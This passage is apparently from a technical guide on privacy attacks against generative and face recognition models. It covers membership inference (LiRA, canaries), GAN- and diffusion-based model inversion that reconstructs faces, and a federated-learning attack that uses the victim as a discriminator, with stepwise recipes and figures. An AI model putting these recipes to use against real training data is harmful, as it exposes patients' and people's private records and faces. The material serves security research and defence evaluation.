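A GAN can memorise a few hundred faces, but with many thousands it has to learn what they have in common. A hospital with 500 scans of a rare disease is therefore vulnerable even if it releases only samples. More data gives much less protection once the discriminator leaks. For another GAN, trained on 8,192 medical records, the AUC was 0.56 with samples only and 0.98 with the discriminator. The hospital loses nothing by deleting the discriminator after training unless it plans to continue training later.

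### Why average accuracy misleads

The AUC, like the advantage in a privacy game, is an average, so it can hide a few confident identifications. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that those identifications are the real breach and recommends reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, as many researchers have since done.

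Suppose an attacker has scans of 101,000 people, and a hospital trained a GAN on 1,000 of them. The attacker can choose between two attacks with these invented error rates:

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (share of members named) | 60% | 5% |
| False positive rate (share of non-members named) | 40% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of each | 60% | 52.45% |
| Members named, out of 1,000 | 600 | 50 |
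| Non-members named, out of 100,000 | 40,000 | 100 |
| Share of named people who are members | 1.5% | 33% |

Attack X is more accurate, but a person it flags is almost certainly not a patient. A person flagged by Attack Y has a one in three chance of being a patient, up from about one in 100 before the attack. If Attack Y's false positive rate fell to 0.01%, that chance would be 50 in 60, or 83%. The company's detector also had trouble with false alarms because attacks were rare among its queries, but here false alarms protect the defender.

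Carlini and colleagues found this pattern in published attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The simplest attack, which labels a picture a member whenever the model's loss on it is low, was about 60% accurate. Yet it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. Another attack, with 53.5% accuracy, did better at a low false positive rate. It found 2.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with the 0.1% that guessing would find.

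The same paper introduces LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which judges each record by its own standard:

1. Train many shadow models, which imitate the target, half of them with the record in the training set and half without.
2. Note each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 1.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the rest.
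4. Query the target and calculate how much more likely its value is under the first curve than under the second.

For example, suppose the target is 99.5% confident about a photograph, which converts to 5.3. If the curves are centred on 6 with the photograph in the training data and 2 without it, each with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 5.3 is about 176 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. For an easier photograph, with curves centred on 5.5 and 5.0, the same value is only 1.02 times as likely for a member, so the attacker learns almost nothing from it.

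With 256 shadow models, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It worked just as well when the shadow models' data did not overlap with the target's, but less well when their data came from a different source. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), LiRA is still widely regarded as the best black-box attack at extremely low false positive rates.

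### Defences built around a simulated attacker

Adversarial regularisation, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr proposed in 2018, trains a classifier f against a simulated attacker h:

min over f of ( classification loss + λ × max over h of ( E[log h on members] + E[log(1 − h) on non-members] ) )

Here h uses the classifier's answer for a record to estimate the probability that the record is a member. The part inside the maximum is the GAN formula with members in place of real pictures and non-members in place of generated ones. Training rewards the classifier for giving both groups the same kind of answer. A larger λ puts more weight on privacy and usually lowers accuracy. The defender must also set aside records for h to use as non-members.

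MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues published in 2019, changes a trained classifier's answers without changing the classifier itself. The defender trains a membership classifier, then adds noise to each set of confidence scores so that the membership classifier guesses wrongly but the top label stays the same. For instance, scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 might become 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The defender is using evasion against an attacker's model. Like other defenses that change a model's answers, MemGuard works only for a hosted model.

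Both defences work only if the simulated attacker is at least as good as the real one. Assuming that it is amounts to the same mistake as treating a GAN's discriminator as the real opponent. Neither defence applies directly to generators, because generators have no confidence scores to disguise.

### The defences tested again

In a 2021 paper, Song and Mittal retested both defences with attacks adapted to them and found that the defences protected less than their developers had reported. However, Carlini and colleagues point out that such tests had shown only that attackers could succeed on average. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, Song and Mittal's attack found 0.1% of CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. It therefore remained unclear whether the defences could still stop attackers from confidently identifying members.

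Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argued in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that even the true positive rate at a low false positive rate can hide the worst cases, because researchers usually calculate it over a whole dataset. They used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the risk to each picture separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected about 4% of members overall, but it detected the most vulnerable picture 99.9% of the time. The pictures most at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land.

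Few researchers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues propose planting 500 artificial records, called canaries, that are about as exposed as the most vulnerable real records. Mislabelled pictures usually work well as canaries. If each canary is in a random half of the training sets, 64 models are enough.

They tested five defences that had not already been circumvented, using an attack and canaries suited to each. One, HAMP, randomises confidence scores but keeps the order of the labels, much as MemGuard keeps the top label. Against HAMP, LiRA identified only 2.1% of members. An attack that ignored the scores and checked only whether the model correctly labelled 18 shifted or mirrored versions of a picture identified almost three times as many.

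Another of the five defenses uses synthetic data, which makes it more relevant to GANs. The defender trains a private classifier, trains a generator to produce pictures that suit that classifier, and releases a second classifier trained only on the generated pictures. Some researchers had taken this, and the fact that the generated pictures look nothing like real ones, as evidence of privacy. The defense was among the safest of the five when measured over the whole dataset, but the second worst on canaries, where the attack found 72.2% of members.

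Across the five defences, canaries raised the measured leak by a factor of 2 to more than 50. All the experiments used CIFAR-10 classifiers, so they do not show how much a GAN leaks about its most unusual record. *GAN-Leaks* reports only AUC, so it does not show this for its attacks either.

### GANs trained with differential privacy

The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is to limit how far any one record can move the parameters at each step, then add random noise to the combined update. In a GAN, training the discriminator this way is enough, because the generator takes no real records as input.

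The noise lowers image quality. Hayes and colleagues attacked a GAN trained with this noise, using access to its discriminator. At ε = 1.5 the attack did no better than guessing, and at ε = 28.3 it was correct up to 85% of the time. But they judged the pictures very bad at every ε below 10, the range they considered acceptable for privacy.

Chen and colleagues added as much noise to PGGAN as they could while keeping the pictures good. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures rose only from 14.86 to 15.63, but training took about ten times as long and ε exceeded 10 billion, a value at which the bounds on membership inference are meaningless. The noise still helped in practice, reducing the AUC of attacks with known parameters from 0.68 to 0.59. It did little for small training sets. With 1,024 photographs, the AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.90. For the other GANs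 they studied, differential privacy made the samples unacceptably poor.

Aerni and colleagues found a similar effect in classifiers. They tuned differentially private training to reach 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with ε above 100 million. They then tested it and five other defences with the same kind of attack, and the defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. At about 92% accuracy, even differentially private training no longer gave reasonable protection, possibly because a model has to memorise rare pictures to become that accurate.

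A hospital could reasonably use weak noise as one of several precautions, but it should not tell patients that differential privacy guarantees their anonymity. A simpler measure is to randomly switch off connections in the discriminator during training. In one of *LOGAN*'s face tests, this reduced the discriminator attack's advantage over guessing from 52 to 23 percentage points, although it slowed training considerably.

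### Synthetic tables and diffusion models

Many organisations now release a table of synthetic records but keep the generator private. *SynQP* (2026) notes that withholding the model avoids most attacks that need it. Attackers can still target the table itself. *Synth-MIA* (2025) sorts these attacks by what the attacker has, in levels much like those for GANs. The attacker first has only the synthetic table, then also reference data from the same population, and then the model.

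Gen-LRA, one of the newer attacks, needs no access to the generator. It measures how much adding a person's record to a reference model's data raises the likelihood that model assigns to nearby synthetic records. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) compared it with other attacks on 35 datasets and nine kinds of generator, in more than 10,000 runs. Gen-LRA came first more than twice as often as any other attack, and did particularly well when a generator had nearly memorised its training data.

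An attacker with more computing power can adapt shadow models by training many generators, some with the person's record and some without, and comparing their output. *ReMIA* (2026) calls this the state of the art against synthetic data. The attack assumes that the attacker knows how the defender's generator is built and has auxiliary data from the same distribution, which may be hard to get for a rare disease.

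Other generators besides GANs can also reveal whether a record was in their training data. In tests on health and census data, *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) found that tables from Bayesian networks, an older statistical method, were the most vulnerable in most cases. Replacing a GAN with a simpler model therefore does not by itself protect the training records.

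Methods designed for GANs do not transfer well to diffusion models, according to *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025). Most newer attacks add noise to a picture and measure how accurately the model reconstructs it, since models tend to reconstruct pictures from their training data more accurately. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes the usual assumption as "grey-box", meaning that the attacker sees the intermediate results of removing the noise. Services that return only finished pictures do not provide this access.

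These attacks now need fewer queries. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how crowded the training data are around the picture. It reports that two queries can be enough to beat earlier attacks that used 30, and that the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is up to three times as high as before. Query limits would hardly affect an attack that needs two queries. But a 1% false positive rate would mean 1,000 wrongly named people in the hospital example, so this result alone does not show that an attacker could identify individuals in a large population.

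*Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, lists several defences for diffusion models, including SMP-LoRA, which it credits with hiding whether a record was in the training data while keeping image quality high. Given what happened to earlier defences, a hospital should wait for tests on unusual records, using attacks adapted to the defence, before relying on one.

### Both sides of membership inference with GANs

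| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Decide whether a given record was in the training set (a privacy violation), with few false accusations. |
| Attacker's knowledge | The record itself. Calibration needs similar data, and shadow models also need a good idea of how the target was trained. |
| Attacker's access | Generated samples at least. Control of the latent vector, the generator's parameters or the discriminator usually makes the attack more successful. |
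| Attacker's resources | 20,000 samples for a nearest-sample search, or about 1.6 million to train a substitute discriminator. Possibly hundreds of shadow models. |
| Attacker's constraints | When members are rare among the candidates, even a low false positive rate produces mostly wrong accusations. |
| Defender's goal | Release useful samples or a useful model without revealing any individual's membership, including that of unusual people. |
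| Defender's control | The size of the training set, when to stop training, differential privacy, whether to delete the discriminator, and whether to release samples or the model. |
| Defender's observation | Queries to a hosted generator. Nothing once the samples or the model are public. |
| Defender's knowledge | Every training record, so the defender can run the attacks and plant canaries before release. Usually not what auxiliary data the attacker has. |
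| Defender's costs | Poorer samples and training that can take ten times as long with differential privacy; many extra training runs for a test with canaries. |
| Defender's timing | Almost everything has to happen before release. The defender cannot withdraw samples that others have saved. |

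## GANs used to reconstruct training data from a finished model

In model inversion, the attacker may have only a name from a face recognition model's list and want to know what that person looks like, whereas an attacker who tests for membership already has the record. The result of model inversion is usually a new picture with the person's features, not a copy of a training photograph. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al., 2022) compares the attacker to a sketch artist who works from what the model has learned about a face.

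Papers report successful inversion of both face recognition models and models that detect diseases on chest X-rays, but the harm depends on what the labels stand for. In a face recognition model, each label is one person, so a typical picture for that label shows that person's face. In a chest X-ray model, each label covers many patients, so a typical picture shows what the disease looks like and reveals little about any one patient.

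### Inversion without a GAN

Fredrikson and colleagues published the first such attack in 2014 and used it to infer patients' genetic markers from a linear model that predicted doses of a medicine. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended the idea to face recognition. The attacker looks for the picture x that gives the model the highest confidence f(c | x) that it shows person c:

x* = arg min over x of −log f(c | x)

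The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the model's confidence, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. With small networks and greyscale pictures, this produced blurred faces that could be matched to the right person more often than by chance.

Model inversion fails against deep networks when the attacker can adjust every pixel freely. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, tried this on three networks trained to recognise 1,000 celebrities. The resulting images looked like meaningless patterns, and a separate classifier recognised the intended person in about 0% of them. The target networks still gave them the intended labels. Because the pixels were unconstrained, the attack produced inputs suited to evasion instead of reconstructing faces.

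### Searching among a generator's faces

Zhang and colleagues' own attack, GMI (generative model inversion), searches only among faces that a generator can produce:

1. Train a GAN on public photographs of faces. They need not show anyone from the private training set.
2. Fix both networks, draw a random latent vector z, and take 1,500 gradient steps that reduce L(z), defined below.
3. Repeat from five starting points and keep the result with the lowest identity loss.

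L(z) = −D(G(z)) − λ log f(c | G(z))

The first term is the prior loss, which is low when the discriminator scores the picture as realistic. In this type of GAN, that score has no fixed range. The second term is the identity loss, −log f(c | G(z)), multiplied by a weight λ. The identity loss is low when the target model assigns a high probability to the picture showing person c.

Zhang and colleagues set λ to 100. A picture with a realism score of 5 and a confidence of 0.5 then has L = −5 + 69.3 = 64.3, while one with a realism score of 2 and a confidence of 0.9 has L = −2 + 10.5 = 8.5. The search selects the second picture, though it is less realistic, because the identity loss dominates. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey, presents this kind of weighted sum as the standard objective, whether the attacker trains the generator or downloads one.

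The separate classifier recognised the intended person in 28 to 46% of GMI's results, depending on the target network. Faces generated from public data alone scored 0%, which suggests that the information came from the target network. The rate rose to 78 to 82% when the attacker also had a photograph of the person with the middle of the face blocked out, but a network that filled in the blocked area from public data alone reached 34%.

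Zhang and colleagues also prove, under their definitions, that a model is more exposed to inversion when its predictions depend more on the sensitive features. To recognise someone, a model must learn what distinguishes that face from others, which is the information the attacker wants. A defence can try to make this information harder to extract, but it cannot remove all of it from a model that still recognises the person.

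### A generator tailored to the target

GMI's discriminator learns what faces look like in general, but not which features the target model uses. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2020) first runs the public photographs through the target model and records the confidence it assigns to each name. It then trains the discriminator to predict these confidences as well as detect generated pictures, which encourages the generator to preserve the features that the target uses.

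The KEDMI attack also replaces the search for one latent vector with a search for a mean μ and a spread σ. The attacker then draws latent vectors z = μ + σε, where ε is random, and gets several pictures of the same person with different poses, expressions or hair.

An experiment on handwritten digits shows why the tailoring helps. The target recognised only the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker's public data contained only 5 to 9. When used to reconstruct a 0, GMI tended to produce a 6, which the target confidently labelled 0 because it had no label for 6. A classifier trained on all ten digits recognised 8% of GMI's results and 68% of KEDMI's as the intended digit.

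The next table gives the share of reconstructed faces that the separate classifier recognised.

| Target network | GMI, reported by Zhang and colleagues | GMI, measured by Chen and colleagues | KEDMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 21% | 72% |
| ResNet-152 | 44% | 32% | 81% |
| face.evoLVe | 46% | 31% | 81% |

The two sets of GMI results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues kept the best of five attempts, judged by identity loss, while Chen and colleagues averaged the results of five attempts.

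Several models trained on the same photographs leak more about them together than one model does alone. Chen and colleagues raised KEDMI's success rate to between 90 and 92% by attacking two of the networks together, and to 95% with all three. The face recognition company replaces its model every three months, so an attacker who obtains several versions might also have more success. However, Chen and colleagues combined models of different designs, not successive versions of one model.

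Because the GAN is tailored to its target, the attacker must train a new one for each target. KEDMI also did much worse when the public photographs came from a different collection. Its success against VGG16 fell from 72% to 36% with photographs from Flickr, and to 13% with a collection that included many poorly lit or partly hidden faces.

### A downloaded generator

Struppek and colleagues download StyleGAN2, a public generator of high-resolution faces, instead of training their own GAN. The same generator can be reused against many targets. They also drop the discriminator, because it would make the images more like the generator's own training photographs, while the attacker needs them to be more like the target's.

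Plug & Play Attacks also replace the usual identity loss with the Poincaré distance, which keeps the gradient larger. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the model's raw score for person c is f(c | x) − 1. Its size is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99, so the search almost stops once the model is confident, even if the face is wrong. Plug & Play Attacks also crop each picture at random before passing it to the target model, and at the end keep the pictures whose scores stay highest under such changes.

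*A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents IF-GMI, an attack that adjusts the numbers passed between the generator's layers as well as the latent vector. This lets it produce faces that no latent vector alone would give. A limit on these adjustments keeps the pictures realistic.

Struppek and colleagues warn that high confidence from the target model does not guarantee a good likeness. They show three generated faces that differ strongly from the intended person, although the model's confidence in each is close to 1. An attacker who has no photograph of the person can hardly tell such failures from real leaks.

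### Whether the faces are likenesses

Researchers have photographs of the person to compare with the reconstruction, but most use an evaluation classifier instead. This is a second network trained on the same private photographs as the attacked model to recognise the same people. The attack counts as a success if the classifier identifies the reconstruction as the intended person.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that this classifier makes many of the target's mistakes. Deceptive inputs often transfer between models that learned the same task from similar data. The researchers replaced the classifier with Gemini 2.0, a model that accepts pictures and text together. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs of one person and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person.

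The table compares the two measurements. PLG-MI and LOMMA are later attacks that also search a GAN's latent vectors. CelebA, FaceScrub and FFHQ are collections of photographs, and MetFaces contains faces from works of art.

| Attack and target network | Target's training data | Generator's training data | Success by evaluation classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, ResNet18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
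| IF-GMI, ResNet18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet18 | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 90.13% | 79.93% |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 63.07% | 55.27% |
| KEDMI, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 73.13% | 69.53% |
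| KEDMI, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 42.47% | 38.07% |

Ho and colleagues tested 27 setups, four of them with defended targets, and conclude that real success never reaches 80%. The highest figure was 79.93%, but the same setup averaged 80.73% over three repeated runs.

The classifier and Gemini can accept similar numbers of pictures overall while disagreeing about individual ones. For KEDMI with CelebA photographs, the classifier accepted 74.59% of the pictures Gemini accepted and 69.80% of those Gemini rejected. For PLG-MI with the same dataset, the classifier accepted a slightly higher share of the pictures Gemini rejected than of those Gemini accepted. In both cases, the classifier's verdict gives almost no information about whether Gemini found a likeness.

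To test whether deceptive features were responsible, Ho and colleagues gave two classifiers the rejected pictures from one attack. The classifiers accepted 89.04% and 73.95% of them, but fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers paired with random names. This is good evidence that the attack steers pictures towards a label without producing a likeness. It is weaker evidence that deceptive features are the cause, because a rejected reconstruction may still share some real features with the intended person, while a stranger with a random name usually shares none. Photographs of lookalikes would have been a better comparison.

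### How far to trust the new measurement

Gemini also makes mistakes with real photographs. On FaceScrub, it recognised the same person 93.84% of the time and wrongly matched different people 4.41% of the time. On CelebA, it wrongly matched different people 8.25% of the time.

Reconstructions were harder to judge. Four people judged each of 300 reconstructed pictures, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the pictures that people had accepted, but also 22.88% of those they had rejected. In a separate comparison in the same paper, this false positive rate is 15.13%, and the evaluation classifier's is 43.70%.

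These errors matter most when true success is rare. If p is the share of real likenesses, Gemini's acceptance rate should be

0.9516p + 0.2288(1 − p)

Setting this equal to 28.37%, the result for Plug & Play on FaceScrub, gives a p of about 8%. The same correction hardly changes the 79.93% for LOMMA. It gives an impossible negative share for the generator trained on artworks, so Gemini's error rate must vary between attacks. The 8% is therefore only a sign that the real figure could be well below 28%.

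The 1.56% figure could be too low because of the artworks. Ho and colleagues told Gemini to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, but did not mention painting, so Gemini might answer "no" even when a painted face reveals what someone looks like.

The human test supports a milder criticism of the old method than the main results do. The evaluation classifier accepted 90.09% of the Plug & Play reconstructions that Gemini judged to be failures, but its false positive rate was 43.70% when human judgements were the reference. These figures are not directly comparable, because the human test mixed ten setups and left out disputed pictures. Still, people's judgement is closer to what matters here, and even 43.70% is far too high for a measure of privacy.

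The comparison between generators depends less on these errors. When the target was trained on CelebA, training the generator on FFHQ instead of other CelebA photographs reduced success by 25 to 31 percentage points in the table, according to Gemini. An outsider who collects photographs from the web is closer to the FFHQ case. The amount of data seems to matter less than its source. When Zhang and colleagues cut the number of people in GMI's public data from 1,000 to 100, success fell by at most seven points.

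### A different evaluation classifier

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) is the closest to a reply to Ho and colleagues' finding. It does not discuss that finding, but it also questions the usual measurement. Smith, Torp and Breuer scored the same reconstructions with the standard evaluation classifier and with an adversarially trained one. For an undefended FaceScrub model, switching to the adversarially trained classifier lowered measured success from 82.3% to 46.3%, which fits the claim that the standard classifier accepts too much. For a target model that had itself undergone strong adversarial training, the same switch raised measured success from 43.0% to 90.1%.

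Smith and colleagues conclude that the standard classifier misses visible features recovered from such targets. They may be right, but deceptive features could also transfer between two adversarially trained networks. They treat neither classifier as correct, and only human judges or a very different model could settle the question. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) partly addresses this by using face-matching networks other than the one under attack.

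### Attacks without the model file

GMI, KEDMI and Plug & Play Attacks calculate gradients through the target, so they need its parameters. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) calls GMI and KEDMI black-box because their core idea requires only the target's outputs, but their developers describe both as white-box. A company that hosts its model faces the white-box versions only if somebody steals the model file or its cloud provider is the attacker.

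An attacker who sees confidence scores can estimate gradients by querying the model, as in model extraction. GMI takes 7,500 steps per person. If each step needed 11 queries, as MAZE's estimates do, one face would take 82,500 queries. At the worked example's price of $0.01 per query, that would cost $825, more than the rival's $500. This estimate is rough, and a search designed for queries should need fewer. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025), for example, restricts the search to combinations of a limited number of standard face patterns.

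In 2019, Yang and colleagues proposed another method, training a separate network to turn the target's outputs back into pictures. The attacker could send 20,000 auxiliary photographs to the face recognition service for $200, train the network on the outputs, and then use it for any number of people. However, the method needs informative outputs, and the service returns only one name and one score.

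In a label-only attack, the attacker can't see the scores either, so they must make larger changes to the latent vector to find where the label switches to another person. BREP-MI (Kahla et al., 2022) moves the latent vector away from these boundaries, towards faces that keep the intended label even after larger changes.

An attacker with less access to a model does not necessarily reconstruct worse images. Ho and colleagues tested the label-only attack BREP-MI on a VGG16 network trained on CelebA, and Gemini accepted 72.91% of its results, compared with 69.53% for white-box KEDMI. They do not say what data BREP-MI's generator was trained on, so the comparison is only rough. It still suggests that hiding the model's confidence scores is a weak defence on its own, and that it mainly forces the attacker to make more queries.

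### Defences and their costs

Four defences change how the company trains the model, so they still apply after someone publishes or steals it:

- MID penalises the model for retaining information about its input pictures in its internal features.
- BiDO applies a similar penalty, and adds a reward for features that help to predict the label.
- Transfer learning starts from a network trained on public pictures and leaves its early layers unchanged. Only the later layers learn from the private photographs.
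- Negative label smoothing trains the model to be overconfident, which disrupts the gradients that the attacker follows.

Ordinary training sets a target score of 1 for the right name and 0 for every other name. Negative label smoothing moves these targets slightly above 1 and slightly below 0. With five names and a smoothing value of −0.05, the right name's target becomes 1.04 and each of the others becomes −0.01.

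Smith and colleagues tested all four on a ResNet-152 network. They first ran Plug & Play with its standard settings, then changed its loss and made the initial step size ten times as large. One of their losses itself uses negative label smoothing. This loss still has a gradient of about 0.05 with respect to the correct name's raw score when the model's confidence approaches 1, so the search can continue. In the table, accuracy is the share of ordinary test photographs that the model labels correctly.

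| Defence | Accuracy, CelebA | Accuracy, FaceScrub | Standard attack, FaceScrub | Adapted attack, FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 80.2% | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 74.7% | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Transfer learning | 81.4% | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Negative label smoothing | 80.5% | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |

On CelebA, the defences reduced accuracy by between 3.1 and 9.8 percentage points. Negative label smoothing looked best on FaceScrub until the attack was adapted. It had been tested against a larger step size and a different loss, but not both at once. On CelebA, the adapted attack succeeded more often against MID (78.1%) than against the undefended model (69.5%).

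These success rates come from the standard evaluation classifier, so they may include many false positives. Ho and colleagues measured two of the defences with Gemini, on a ResNet101 network trained on FaceScrub:

| Defence | Success by evaluation classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.69% | 28.68% |
| Transfer learning | 34.17% | 25.09% |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.56% | 10.54% |

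Transfer learning prevents about 60% of successful attacks by the old measure but about 12% by the new one. Ho and colleagues suggest that the defence makes the target's features less like the evaluation classifier's, so pictures that deceive the target are less likely to deceive the evaluation classifier too. If so, the defence mostly reduces false positives and does little to protect the people in the photographs. Negative label smoothing keeps more of its benefit, about 63%, but this test used the standard attack, which Smith and colleagues improved on.

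Ho and colleagues did not score MID or BiDO with Gemini, and Smith and colleagues did not have people or a multimodal model check the likenesses from their adapted attacks. It is therefore still unknown how well any of the four defenses protects against a capable attacker.

Protection against evasion may increase the risk of inversion. Smith and colleagues found that models which resist small deceptive changes to their inputs tend to leak more recognisable faces. They used resistance to evasion and ordinary accuracy to predict leakage for models not used to fit the prediction, and explained about 74% of the variation by one measure. They attribute the leakage to robust models' reliance on visible features, such as the shape of the eyes and mouth, which a face generator can also reproduce. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) gives a related explanation,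 that a model leaks more when its gradients point in directions the generator can follow. But when Smith and colleagues measured this alignment directly, it predicted leakage poorly.

Differential privacy protects against these attacks less than its guarantee might suggest. Zhang and colleagues attacked digit classifiers trained with it and still recovered information at ε = 0.1. The guarantee covered only individual pictures, whereas the attacker wanted to learn what thousands of pictures of the same digit have in common. For faces, a company could protect all of one person's photographs together. But if that guarantee were strong, the model would have to be much the same without those photographs, so it couldn't learn to recognise the person.

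Many face recognition systems turn each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that they compare with stored templates. This avoids part of the problem because the model isn't trained on a fixed list of customers and so has no label for each customer to invert. However, an attacker can target the stored templates. *LBFTI* (2026) trains on faces and templates collected through queries, then reconstructs faces from stolen templates.

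### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models can replace the GAN as the source of realistic faces. *DiffMI* (2025) uses one to attack face recognition systems. It does not train a new generator for each target, similar to how Plug & Play Attacks use a downloaded GAN. A label-only attack from 2024 also uses a diffusion model. More realistic faces do not necessarily look more like the real person, and Ho and colleagues' 27 setups include only GAN-based attacks, so the false positive rate of the diffusion attacks is still an open question.

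Other attacks target models that answer questions about pictures. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) reports that people judged that 53.42 to 61.21% of reconstructions showed the right subject, in tests on two datasets of faces and one of dogs. It also reconstructs celebrities' faces from a publicly released model. These results are more convincing with human judgement than they would be with only a classifier's output.

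The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) concludes that reconstruction quality depends on how good the generative model is and how much the target model reveals. The company controls only how much its own model reveals. Public generators will probably keep improving, so a model that leaks only vague faces today could leak better ones later, even if it is unchanged.

### Both sides of GAN-based inversion

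| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Produce a recognisable picture of someone in the training data (a privacy violation). |
| Attacker's knowledge | Which label to attack, and what kind of picture the model accepts. The attacker needs no photograph of the person, though a partly hidden one helps. |
| Attacker's access | The model's parameters for GMI, KEDMI and Plug & Play Attacks. Scores or labels for the black-box versions. |
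| Attacker's resources | Public photographs similar to the private ones, or a downloaded generator. Without the parameters, possibly tens of thousands of queries per person. |
| Attacker's constraints | The generator can produce only certain faces. Without a real photograph, the attacker cannot reliably tell a likeness from a false positive. |
| Defender's goal | Recognise people without revealing their faces to someone who queries or steals the model. |
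| Defender's control | The training method, whether to publish the model, what the answers contain, and whether to train on a fixed list of people. |
| Defender's observation | Queries to a hosted model. Nothing once the attacker has the file. |
| Defender's knowledge | The real photographs, so the defender can run an attack before release and ask people to judge the results. Usually not which generator an attacker will use. |
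| Defender's costs | About 3 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on CelebA for the four training defences. Less leakage may also mean less resistance to evasion. |
| Defender's timing | Mostly before release. The company can replace a hosted model, but people cannot replace their faces. |

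## GANs used by a participant in shared training

A participant in federated learning receives new model parameters each round and can send changes back, whereas an attacker who inverts a finished model has only one fixed set of parameters to study. The participant can therefore both attack the privacy of the other participants and poison the model they are training.

In round t, the server sends the shared model M_t to N participants. Each participant k trains it on local data and returns an update u_k, the resulting change in the parameters. The server averages the updates:

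M_(t+1) = M_t + (u_1 + … + u_N) / N

A participant who keeps two successive versions of the model can subtract one from the other, multiply by N and take away their own update. This leaves the sum of everyone else's updates or, if there are only two participants, the other participant's update.

### The victim as half of a GAN

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, describe an attacker who wants to know what the pictures in class a look like when only the victim has any. The shared model can already tell class a from the other classes, so the attacker uses it as a discriminator:

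1. Download the shared model and make a copy.
2. Train a generator until the copy assigns its pictures to class a.
3. Label the generated pictures as class c, which the attacker has claimed as their own, and add them to the local training data.
4. Train on these data and upload the update as usual.
5. Wait for the victim to train the shared model on the real pictures of class a, then start again.

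The false label in step 3 makes the victim reveal more. Classes a and c now contain similar pictures, so the victim's training teaches the shared model whatever details still separate them. The shared model serves as the discriminator, which the attacker trains on fakes and the victim unknowingly trains on real pictures. For example, if the generated 3s have thicker strokes than the victim's, the shared model learns to use stroke thickness, and the generator can then correct its strokes.

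The experiments used an existing shared-training system in which participants take turns and can exchange only some of the parameters. On MNIST, the victim had the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker had 5 to 9 and the extra class. The generator produced recognisable digits even when each side uploaded and downloaded only 10% of the parameters. The false label made the digits visibly clearer after 50 passes through the data per participant. The results were good once the shared model was about 80% accurate.

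Hitaj and colleagues also used 400 photographs, ten of each of 40 people. In the largest test, 40 honest participants each had one person's photographs, and the attacker had none. The generator still produced a face resembling the victim's.

This evidence is a set of pictures for the reader to compare, with no success rate or panel of judges. Each generated digit appears beside the most similar picture in the victim's data, which makes the likeness look as good as possible. The tests show that the attack can work but give little idea how often it would.

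### What the attack reveals

Hitaj and colleagues call federated learning "fundamentally broken" and conclude that record-level differential privacy does not stop their attack. In their tests, the generator still worked when participants added noise with a privacy budget of 10 or 100 for each shared parameter. With a budget of 0.01, both the generator and the shared model failed.

These budgets are too large to settle the question. A budget of 10 for a single parameter already allows a membership inference advantage of more than 0.999, and participants share many parameters in every round. Hitaj and colleagues concede that such noise may have little effect. They mention a method that reduces the total budget to a single digit, but they did not test it.

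The argument for their conclusion is stronger than the experiment. The attacker wants to learn what all the pictures in a class have in common, as in the inversion attack by Zhang and colleagues, and record-level protection does not hide this.

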